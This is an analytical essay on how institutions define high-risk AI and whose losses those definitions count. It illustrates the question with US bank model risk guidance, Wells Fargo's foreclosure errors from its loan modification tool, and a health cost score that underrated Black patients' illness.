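# Whose harm counts when institutions define which AI systems are high risk

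## Three answers to the question of whose risk is measured

Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems by risk. Lawmakers, supervisors and AI companies reserve their strictest duties for the systems they call high risk, high impact or dangerous, and place few or no duties on the rest. If a system has one of these labels, someone may have to test it before use, document how it works, put a person in charge of overseeing it and give people a way to appeal. Otherwise, the same rule may require none of this, and any protection comes from general law, such as discrimination law.

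In these rules, the provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a bank, employer or benefits agency, uses the system in its own work. An affected person is anyone the system's output has consequences for, whether or not they use the system. If a program scores a woman's benefit claim, she is an affected person, and she may never learn that the program exists.

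*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of a voluntary guide from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends the same kind of sorting. The risks that an organisation itself judges to be highest should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process, while a low rating may justify less. The chapter also recommends that development and deployment stop if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk.

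### Probability and severity

Most definitions of risk combine how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the full guide, risk is a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act combines the probability of harm with its severity, as the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, notes in the glossary to its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). In its simplest form the calculation is a sum over everything that could go wrong:

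R = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here each p is the probability of one event and each L is the loss if that event happens.

The formula cannot produce a score until someone decides whose loss L measures. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly refuses a mortgage to an applicant who would have repaid it. The bank loses the profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose the chance to own a home. The probability of the error is the same in both calculations, so whether the score is low or high depends only on whose loss is counted. NIST lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet as possible victims of harm, but such a list does not settle whose loss to count because it does not rank them.

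### Institution, person, society

Under an institution-centred definition, the assessor counts harm to the organisation that uses the system, such as financial loss, legal exposure or damage to its reputation. A bank uses this kind of definition when it ranks its models by how much it would lose if each one failed.

Much of this practice takes its wording from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2018). The definition doesn't specify whose objectives, but the standard's stated scope is "risk faced by organizations", and the introduction to the 2009 edition referred to "an organization's objectives". Current work on AI also takes this approach. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide to help organisations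 express technology risks, including those from AI, in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other business risks.

The ISO definition can include harm to people outside the organisation. A note to the definition, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) reprints in *Risk*, allows objectives of different kinds and at different levels. If a hospital makes patient safety one of its objectives, harm to a patient counts as risk. But it counts because the hospital chose that objective, and a hospital that left it out would still be following the definition.

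With a person-centred definition, the assessor counts harm to the health, safety, rights or opportunities of the people a system affects. On this view, a hiring tool that turns away qualified applicants is risky even if the employer fills every vacancy and loses no money. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, explicitly distinguish this kind of risk from business risk. They create no new legal obligations, but they set out what the UN expects of every company. The UN human rights office's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014) defines an enterprise's human rights risks as those its operations pose to human rights. It treats the enterprise's own legal liability or reputational damage as separate, but notes that the two often go together. The official commentary, which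 appears in Shift's *About This Interactive Version*, allows a company to handle both in one system if it goes beyond "material risks to the company itself, to include risks to rights-holders".

The OECD calls its version of this approach "outward-facing". It defines risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including impacts a company is linked to only through a supplier or customer.

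In the parallel tradition of safety engineering, ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast it with ISO 31000 in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They give Guide 51 priority on content for the most capable general-purpose AI because they consider protecting life and physical integrity the main objective there.

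Society-centred definitions count only large-scale outcomes, which may be systemic (harm that spreads through society) or catastrophic (mass death or vast damage). A typical example is an AI model that could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. There is no particular victim when the assessor rates the model, and the probability of harm may be very low, but the loss would be enormous.

All three perspectives appear in the US framework. In a figure of example harms, NIST separates harm to people, harm to an organisation and harm to an ecosystem. Harm to people covers harm to civil liberties, rights and safety, discrimination against groups, and harm to society. Harm to an organisation covers damage to its operations or reputation, security breaches and monetary loss. Harm to an ecosystem includes harm to the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment. These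 categories do not exactly match the three kinds of definition. A society-centred definition would cover both societal harm, which NIST places under "people", and a financial crisis, which it places under "ecosystem".

### How an institution's own risks enter the picture

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) describes how an organisation's concern with protecting itself can influence its work of protecting others. It distinguishes societal risks, which are threats to members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which are threats to regulatory organisations or to the legitimacy of their rules and methods.

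No regulator prevents every failure, because knowledge is uncertain, budgets are limited and some firms disobey. Under loose governance, such failures can go unnoticed for years. *Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006) gives the example of British abattoirs in the early 1990s, where the authorities failed to enforce controls on BSE ("mad cow disease"). Tighter scrutiny and audit expose failures, and each one then threatens the regulator as well as the public. Regulators can partly defend themselves by describing their work in terms of risk, because giving a probability of failure means admitting in advance that things will sometimes go wrong. Rothstein argues that state agencies came to treat offenders on probation, mental health patients and child welfare as risk management problems as the agencies became more accountable for failures.

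Rothstein and colleagues describe "colonization" as a spiral rather than a simple takeover. Regulating societal risks creates institutional ones, and managing those changes how regulators take account of societal risks, with consequences that could be good or bad. The regulator's exposure to blame starts to shape which dangers it looks for and how. Merkelsen (2018) takes a gloomier view in *Institutional Risk*, arguing that regulators increasingly try to shield the institutions that manage social risks from public criticism, and that the resulting expansion of risk management is "even pathological".

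This theory is about regulators, so it does not automatically extend to a bank or an employer that deploys an AI system. Power's lecture to British accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), is a better basis for extending it. Power separates primary risk from secondary risk, using auditors as the main case. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power sees attention shifting towards secondary risk in professional bodies, corporations, universities and hospitals. Power, Scheytt and colleagues later argued in *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (2009) that concern for reputation pervades how organisations direct their attention.

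Power's argument seems to fit a benefits agency quite well, because the agency exists to serve claimants but also has to answer for its mistakes, and it can let one kind of risk crowd out the other. The argument fits a private bank or employer less well, since the applicant's welfare was never such a firm's main task and the firm starts from its own losses. Power also raises the objection that primary and secondary risk may be the same thing for an organisation whose main asset is its reputation. The evidence is limited too. Power describes the review of old trade magazines that opens the lecture as "impressionistic", and the lecture is about auditors and the state, not AI. It gives a reason to look for self-protection in how deployers rate their systems, but does not show that deployers rate them that way.

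### Four choices inside any definition

Whose loss counts is the first choice a rule-writer makes, and three more follow from it.

Definitions also differ in the kinds of loss they count. A definition can cover physical injury alone, or it can extend to money, rights, distress and lost opportunities. According to the OECD, harm under the EU AI Act may be material or immaterial, and includes physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. The OECD's own definition of an AI incident covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights, labour or intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Even so, TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, found the OECD's 2026 guidance too general. In *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, it complained that the guidance sets out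 no concrete actions on the risks workers face. Governments can also change the list of losses. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, which the agency is revising.

An assessor can measure loss per person, per incident or in total across all incidents. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions, most clearly for aggregate harm, which is large in total although each instance looks small or tolerable. Conversely, Power observes that the demise of Equitable Life, a British insurer, might look tolerable from a "statistical or systemic point of view", although large numbers of people experienced it as a catastrophe. Some rules add a severity threshold, an amount of death, injury or damage that a harm must reach before it counts.

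Choosing whose risk to measure also involves choosing how to weigh probability against severity. If the assessor multiplies them, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 euros equals a certain loss of 100 euros. For human rights risks, the United Nations instead makes severity the predominant factor and uses probability at most to help decide what to deal with first. It judges severity by how grave the impact is, how many people it affects and whether they can be restored to their earlier position.

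The last choice is who applies the test. Often the organisation that would bear the duties does so, which is known as self-classification. NIST lets organisations rank risks and decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to legal requirements. It also warns that people can oversimplify or game the measurements, and that metrics may reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact. An organisation with an incentive to avoid a high rating has some room to do so even under a well-drafted definition.

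### An invented example

This example is invented, but the Netherlands and Australia have run similar systems. A benefits agency uses a program to score 100,000 claims for signs of fraud. The program wrongly stops 1,000 payments of 3,000 euros each because it marks honest claimants as likely fraudsters. These false positives make up 1% of claims, and the withheld payments total 3 million euros.

An institution-centred assessor measures the risk to the agency itself. Suppose each successful appeal costs the agency 500 euros in staff time and forces it to pay the 3,000 euros it owed. If 100 of the 1,000 underpaid claimants appeal and win, the agency keeps 2.7 million euros that it owes the other 900 and spends 50,000 euros on appeals, so it comes out 2.65 million euros ahead. If all 1,000 win, it is 500,000 euros worse off. It loses money only if at least 858 win. Proper accounts would show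 the withheld money as a debt, but only for errors the agency has noticed. An assessor who looks at cash alone would therefore probably call the system low risk, and the rating would depend mostly on how many victims manage to complain. Including legal exposure and reputation could raise the rating a good deal, especially if a court case or a newspaper investigation looked likely. Adding correct payment to the agency's formal objectives could also raise it a good deal.

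A person-centred assessor begins with the 1,000 claimants. Some people lose 3,000 euros and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss of 30 euros per claim understates the harm to those affected. For a household that lives on the benefit, losing 3,000 euros may mean unpaid rent, and a refund six months later does not undo an eviction. This looks severe on the UN's criteria, and I expect most person-centred rules would give it a high rating.

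An assessor who read Guide 51 narrowly might count only physical injury and could still rate the system low risk. The rating therefore also depends on which kinds of loss the assessor counts.

Under a society-centred definition, the system probably does not count as high risk, because nobody dies as a direct result and 3 million euros is small compared with a national budget. That could change if the provider sold the same program to 50 agencies with the same caseload and error rate. The program would then wrongly stop 50,000 payments worth 150 million euros, and an assessor concerned with systemic harm might classify it as high risk, even though each claimant's position would be the same.

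If the agency classifies its own system, it also decides which of these calculations to make. It will have the number of appeals on file, but it is much less likely to know how many claimants fell behind on their rent, because to find out it would have to contact people its records still list as suspected fraudsters.

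## US bank model rules and the Wells Fargo foreclosure errors

US bank supervision offers perhaps the clearest institution-centred definition of risk in use. Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, what an asset is worth and how much capital to hold. Federal supervisors call the danger of relying on them "model risk" and have published guidance on managing it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the best-known guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

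### What the old and new definitions count

The older definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), describes model risk as the "potential for adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Every consequence the agencies listed falls on the bank: financial loss, poor business and strategic decisions, and damage to the bank's reputation. The definition itself, like ISO 31000, doesn't specify who is harmed, so it could be read to include a customer whom a faulty model turns down. But the agencies also told banks to be more rigorous where a model's failure would have "a particularly harmful impact on a bank's financial condition".

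The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017. According to the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a bank should assess its models objectively because model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". This describes the risk the agencies wanted banks to measure, but it leaves out the harm borne by a customer who loses a house.

The same text warns that staff are less likely to challenge a model when its results benefit them, and that they may wrongly believe model risk is low because the outcomes look good for the bank. The agencies therefore advised banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model. The warning could have helped customers indirectly, but the 2026 guidance omits it, although it still calls for independent challenge.

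The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", whereas the 2011 guidance gave financial loss as one example among several. The revised guidance also drops reputation from its examples, which is consistent with the Federal Reserve's June 2025 announcement that its bank examinations would no longer cover reputational risk.

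The new definition therefore covers fewer kinds of loss, but it changes little about whose loss counts, because the old one was already about the bank. The new wording doesn't specify a victim either, and losing a home is an adverse financial consequence for the family. The agencies also mention "other types of risk events" in their introduction, which leaves a little room for a broader reading. A bank could read the definition to include the family's loss, but the rating method that comes with it gives the bank no reason to.

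### How a bank rates a model under the 2026 guidance

A bank first assesses the model's inherent risk, which depends on how complex the model is, how many assumptions it needs, how much they matter, and how good its data are.

The bank then looks at exposure, meaning how much the model's output matters to its business decisions. The agencies suggest that a bank can measure this with a number such as the size of the portfolio the model affects. Purpose is more a matter of judgement, but models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank above those that do neither.

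Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, which is how much it matters to the bank's business. The bank judges overall risk by considering the model's inherent risk in the context of its materiality. The agencies provide no formula or threshold for any of these judgments.

Suppose a bank uses one model to value a $40 billion mortgage portfolio and another to screen 2,000 requests a year from borrowers in difficulty. A 1% error in the first model misstates the portfolio by $400 million. If the second model gets 1% of its cases wrong, 20 households receive the wrong answer and the bank loses very little. The bank would surely call the valuation model material. It could call the screening model immaterial unless something about the model's purpose suggested otherwise, and it would not consider the effect on the 20 households at any step.

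The agencies say that banks "may deem certain models immaterial". For those models, risk management may consist of keeping track of them, monitoring their performance and watching for conditions that would make them material. Models the bank considers more material call for more thorough oversight. Banks therefore classify their own models, although supervisors can still examine the banks.

### What the guidance leaves out

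Some software is never assessed for materiality because the 2026 guidance covers only "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software, which applies fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same input, if no such theory underlies it. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also included mathematical theories, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

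The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. The OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, so more specific guidance may follow. Waiting makes some sense, but it leaves banks with the least specific advice on their newest tools.

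The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC's version of the old guidance set its threshold at $1 billion. Even a large bank can disregard the new guidance without penalty, since non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The difference is probably small, because a footnote in the guidance preserves the agencies' power to act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But a bank does not break a rule merely by calling a harmful tool immaterial.

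On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, which predict whether a borrower will repay. Judging by its title, the bulletin's appendix, "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues on Credit Scoring Models", dealt with legal compliance as well as the bank's own health. The new guidance has no section on credit scoring or on compliance with lending law.

### The error in Wells Fargo's loan tool

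Wells Fargo, then the fourth-largest US bank by assets, used software to help decide which struggling borrowers could get a loan modification, a change to a mortgage's terms that makes it easier to keep paying. The US Treasury set up the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) after the 2008 financial crisis to encourage these modifications. HAMP paid participating companies $1,000 for each permanent modification and required them to follow its rules on who qualified, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022). The government also provided a free tool for deciding who qualified, but Wells Fargo used its own, according to a lawsuit reported by HousingWire. The bank denied the suit's allegations.

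For borrowers already in foreclosure, the bank's tool overstated the attorneys' fees it included in the eligibility calculation. Borrowers who sued alleged that the bank should have capped the fees at HAMP's limit but had instead added the limit to the fees incurred. To use invented figures, if the limit was $2,000 and the lawyers had charged $1,500, the tool should have used $1,500 but would have used $3,500. As a result, the bank treated some people who qualified for help as if they did not, though it never charged customers the inflated amount.

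Wells Fargo disclosed the error in a quarterly report on 3 August 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had failed to give about 625 customers mortgage modifications for which they qualified, and had then foreclosed on about 400 of them. Wells Fargo set aside $8 million to compensate them. At the time, it said the error had occurred between 2010 and 2015.

Three months later, Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission for the third quarter, described related errors in the maximum fees allowed. These errors affected borrowers in foreclosure between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018. The bank raised its estimate of the customers it had wrongly denied or failed to offer help to about 870. It had completed a foreclosure in about 545 of these cases. Reints (2018) reported the new figures for Fortune and quoted the bank, which called the cause a "calculation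 error".

The $8 million was about 0.15% of the $5.19 billion profit Wells Fargo made in the second quarter of 2018, when it set the money aside. If the bank had known about the error in 2010 and had correctly predicted this cost, it would have had little financial reason to treat the tool as a major risk.

The sums look very different for an individual borrower. Alicia Hernandez, the first named plaintiff in the main lawsuit, owned a condominium in New Jersey. She defaulted in 2012 or 2013, the bank refused her a trial modification, and it foreclosed in 2015. In 2018 she received a letter blaming a miscalculation, with a cheque for about $15,000. The initial $8 million averages $12,800 for each of the first 625 customers. *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that the plaintiffs' expert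 later put the damage to 510 people who had lost their homes at $65 million, or about $127,000 each. That estimate includes lost use of the homes and lost equity (the home's value minus the debt on it), and the bank disputed how to calculate it.

The number of known foreclosures later rose above 545. Soon after the court approved the first settlement in October 2020, Wells Fargo found 741 more borrowers who fit the same description and had also lost their homes. Together with the original 510, that makes about 1,250 people, most of whom the bank found more than two years after its first disclosure.

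### What the bank disputed

The bank's quarterly filing stated that the foreclosures came after the wrongful denials, but not that the denials caused them. In court, the bank argued that the borrowers could not prove causation and damages with evidence common to the whole group. Judge William Alsup partly agreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020). Including everyone refused a modification would have required the court to examine each person's ability to pay, earlier repayment plans and intentions. He therefore limited the group to people who had lost their homes, for whom the court could calculate damages from lost equity.

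The bank reasonably argued that all these borrowers were already behind on their mortgages and that a modification does not guarantee that someone will keep up with the new payments. Some of the 545 would probably have lost their homes anyway, though nobody seems to have established how many. The bank also argued that its contracts did not oblige it to offer modifications, and other courts had accepted similar arguments. The parties settled, so no trial decided these questions.

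However, rating the tool doesn't require knowing which households would have kept their homes. The tool wrongly denied hundreds of people a chance to keep theirs, and it would be surprising if none of them could have used it. A person-centred assessor would count that lost chance even when a particular family's outcome was uncertain.

### The tool under the 2026 test

This comparison applies the 2026 test to a tool whose errors occurred before the test was written. The 2011 guidance, which had a broader definition, was in force for about seven of the eight years in which the errors occurred and did not prevent them. The comparison therefore cannot show that the new wording would have caused harm that the old wording would have stopped.

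It is unclear whether the tool would count as a model in 2026, because public accounts describe the faulty calculation in much more detail than the rest of the program. If the tool only added up a borrower's figures and compared them with programme limits, it was deterministic rule-based software, which the guidance would not cover. If it also estimated whether a modification would bring in more money than a foreclosure, it applied financial theory and would probably be covered. In either case, the mistake itself appears to have been simple arithmetic. A bank would have had a somewhat weaker argument for leaving the tool out under the 2011 definition, which had no complexity requirement and did not explicitly exclude rule-based software.

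If the tool counted as a model, the bank would have to decide whether it was material. The direct cost of the error suggests a low materiality rating. Even if all 870 cases had been HAMP loans, the bank would have missed at most $870,000 in incentive payments for permanent modifications over eight years. But exposure depends on all the decisions a tool affects, not only the wrong ones, and this tool may have affected many. In 2016 the OCC found that an error in one of the bank's loan decision tools had led to wrong escrow amounts (money held for taxes and insurance) in 76,720 accounts and about 184 wrongful modification denials.

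The tool's purpose is a better argument for a high rating. The tool helped the bank apply the government's eligibility rules, and a 2011 OCC order had required the bank to make sure it complied with them. A careful bank could well have called the tool material on that basis, but the reason would have been its own obligations. The argument would have been much weaker if the bank had offered the same help voluntarily, even with the same error and the same foreclosures.

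If the tool had been rated immaterial, the bank would still have monitored its performance, but this error would have been hard to spot from results. A borrower who is wrongly refused help may stay in default and lose the home, just as a borrower who never qualified might. Finding the error required checking the fee calculation itself. The 2011 guidance recommended such checks, including controls to ensure that computer code is correct. Orrick notes that the 2026 text no longer discusses in detail either code verification or the analysis of "overrides", cases in which staff set aside a model's output. Banks may still do both, and a bank that takes validation seriously will presumably continue.

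### Whether separate laws protect the customers

A defender of the bank rules could argue that model risk guidance leaves out harm to customers because its purpose is to keep banks sound, and other laws protect customers. Consumer protection law covers unfair treatment, fair-lending law covers discrimination, and contract law lets borrowers sue. The defender could add that a supervisor who tried to measure every kind of harm with one definition might become worse at both keeping banks sound and protecting customers.

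Laws that protect customers also give a bank a financial reason to count harm to them, but only if the bank expects those laws to be enforced against it. Legal exposure gave the hypothetical benefits agency a similar reason.

Other laws did produce compensation in the Wells Fargo case. The first class settlement paid $18.5 million, on top of $15 million the bank had already given that group, and the second cost the bank about $21.9 million. Both set money aside for severe emotional distress, a loss that neither version of the model guidance mentions. In a separate case, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021) proposed $12 million for borrowers to whom the bank had failed to offer trial modifications. Keller Rohrback, a law firm for the plaintiffs, put the number of these borrowers at roughly 1,830. These sums total about $67 million, only about 1%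 of the bank's profit in the third quarter of 2018.

The legal system was also very slow. The errors began in March 2010, but the bank did not tell the public until August 2018. It had detected the problem twice before making a comprehensive fix that year, according to WBK's *Large National Bank Will Pay $40.3MM to Settle Class Action Suit*, a law firm's summary of the case. Borrowers could hardly have found the problem themselves, because a person told she does not qualify has no obvious way to learn that the software used the wrong legal fees.

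The OCC found unsafe or unsound practices in Wells Fargo's mortgage servicing in 2011, and in 2015 it found that the bank had not made all the corrections it had agreed to. In May 2016 it imposed a $70 million penalty and ended its order against the bank. The related fee errors continued for almost two more years. This counts against the idea that supervision under a separate set of rules will reliably find what a bank's own model checks miss. The separation is also less clear than the defence suggests, because the OCC helped write the model guidance.

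The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted in December 2022, more than twelve years after the first errors. In its *Consent Order* (2022), the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had incorrectly denied loan modifications to qualified borrowers. The agency announced that there were thousands of these denials over at least seven years, and said the bank had known about the problem for years before addressing it. Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting the allegations, Fortune (2022) reported.

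This order required more than $2 billion for customers and a $1.7 billion penalty, according to WBK's *CFPB Closes 2022 with $3.7 Billion Consent Order Against National Bank*. A sum that large could change how any bank rates a model. But the order also covered deposit accounts and car loans, including $1.3 billion of harm across more than 11 million car loan accounts, so the total doesn't show what the mortgage errors alone would have cost. A bank assessing a similar tool could reasonably expect to pay much less than $3.7 billion, and to pay it many years later.

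Fair-lending law would probably not have helped these borrowers, because the main lawsuit did not allege that the error harmed one race or sex more than another. The law matters more for credit models that have unequal effects. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

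By the time the new model guidance appeared in April 2026, federal agencies had been retreating from that doctrine for a year. An April 2025 executive order directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November the CFPB proposed removing it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Mortgage borrowers can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. But a borrower who brings such a claim has to show how a model affects groups of applicants, and the bank holds most of the data.

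## A patient risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

In the bank rules, an organisation's own losses determine how closely it checks a model. Those losses can also influence what the model is built to predict. The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used in the 2010s to find "high-risk" patients. The label applied to people instead of software, and a high rating could help them by bringing dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor.

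Health systems offer this extra help, called care management, to few patients because it is expensive, and they use software to choose those patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of each patient's care, and health systems used that prediction as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for how much care the patient needed.

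### The patients and the gap in illness

The researchers used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The patients received primary care under risk-based contracts, in which a health system typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients cost. The main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but its developers had excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

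Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model works. This team had the model's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same scores, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors record diagnoses.

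To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real product might not achieve this, because the simulation used illnesses already in the records, whereas a working model has to predict them.

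### Equal illness, unequal cost

Suppose Anna and Beth each have four chronic conditions, and full treatment costs $3,000 a year per condition. Anna gets all the treatment she needs and costs $12,000. Beth works shifts, lives far from the clinic and misses a quarter of her treatment, so she costs $9,000. Even if a model predicts both costs exactly, a programme that accepts only patients with predicted costs above $10,000 will give Anna a nurse but not Beth. At $2,250 per condition, Beth would need a fifth condition to qualify.

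In the hospital's data, too, Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The average difference was $1,801 per year, or $1,144 when the researchers also held the specific conditions constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The study did not establish why. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get even for people with insurance, and that lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may also reduce the care they receive.

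### Why a check on performance would pass the score

The researchers tested for bias by comparing the average outcome Y for white patients (W) and Black patients (B) who had the same score R. On this test, a score is unbiased if

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where E means the average. When Y was cost, the score roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y was the number of chronic conditions, the score failed.

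Validation under the US bank guidance mainly checks whether a model performs as intended. A reviewer who checked only that would compare the predictions with actual costs and find little wrong. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by how well costs were predicted when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the case as an example of "label bias", in which the outcome available for training and testing differs from the outcome that matters. More data or a more accurate model would not have solved this problem, because a score that predicted cost better would have reproduced the difference in spending more closely.

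Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at the same enrolment rate within each score band would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the hospital had chosen the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

### What a different target changed

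The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. For each model, the table shows the share of costs and illness found among the top 3% of patients, and the proportion of those patients who were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
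|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, to 26.7%. That is well below the simulated 46.5%, but it is probably a better guide to what a working model could do. The drawback for anyone interested in total spending is that the top group then accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%.

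Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which the paper does not name. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

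This was a test of predictions, so it does not show that any patient became healthier. The researchers continued to work with the manufacturer without pay and hoped to include improvements in a later version of the product. They also offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The gap was measured in 2013–2015 data, so it does not show how the manufacturer's current software performs.

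### When cost is the right target

The manufacturer could reasonably defend predicting cost, because care management was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies made the same choice when they developed similar tools.

The defence is strongest when the user needs to know the cost. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, adjusts its payments to private plans according to their members' expected costs. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) reports that the government used such a cost score to adjust payments for at least 65 million people in 2024, including people outside Medicare. If the payments fell short of what sick people's care costs, insurers would have a reason to avoid those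 people. Cost is therefore the proper target, although past underspending on a group could carry over into the payments for its care.

The defence is weaker for care management, even from the payer's point of view. Evidence cited by Obermeyer and colleagues indicates that these programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive care, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A payer that wanted savings should therefore have been more interested in avoidable costs than in total costs. The model trained on avoidable costs identified more of them than the total-cost model did, and it also selected more Black patients. Part of the harm came from a poor choice of financial target, which an assessor who counted only the institution's losses could have noticed.

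That argument has limits. Beth may need a nurse even if helping her saves nothing, and a payer concerned only with avoidable costs would have no reason to choose her. None of the models directly predicted who would benefit most. The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest need would, which is plausible but a separate claim.

### Proxy targets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build models to predict health costs. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) describes extensive efforts to identify patients with high costs or needs for cost-management programmes, and aims to make cost predictions more accurate and equitable across groups. Better predictions could help patients whose costs earlier models underestimated, but they would not help someone like Beth, whose low cost the model already predicts correctly.

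Predicting diagnoses instead of cost does not remove the problem, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models that chose which people without a recorded diagnosis should be tested. One learned from recorded diagnoses and the other from test results, and each could select 10% of participants overall. For diabetes, the model that learned from test results found 89% of undiagnosed cases among non-white participants, compared with 32% for the model that learned from diagnoses. Both models found the same share of undiagnosed cases among white participants.

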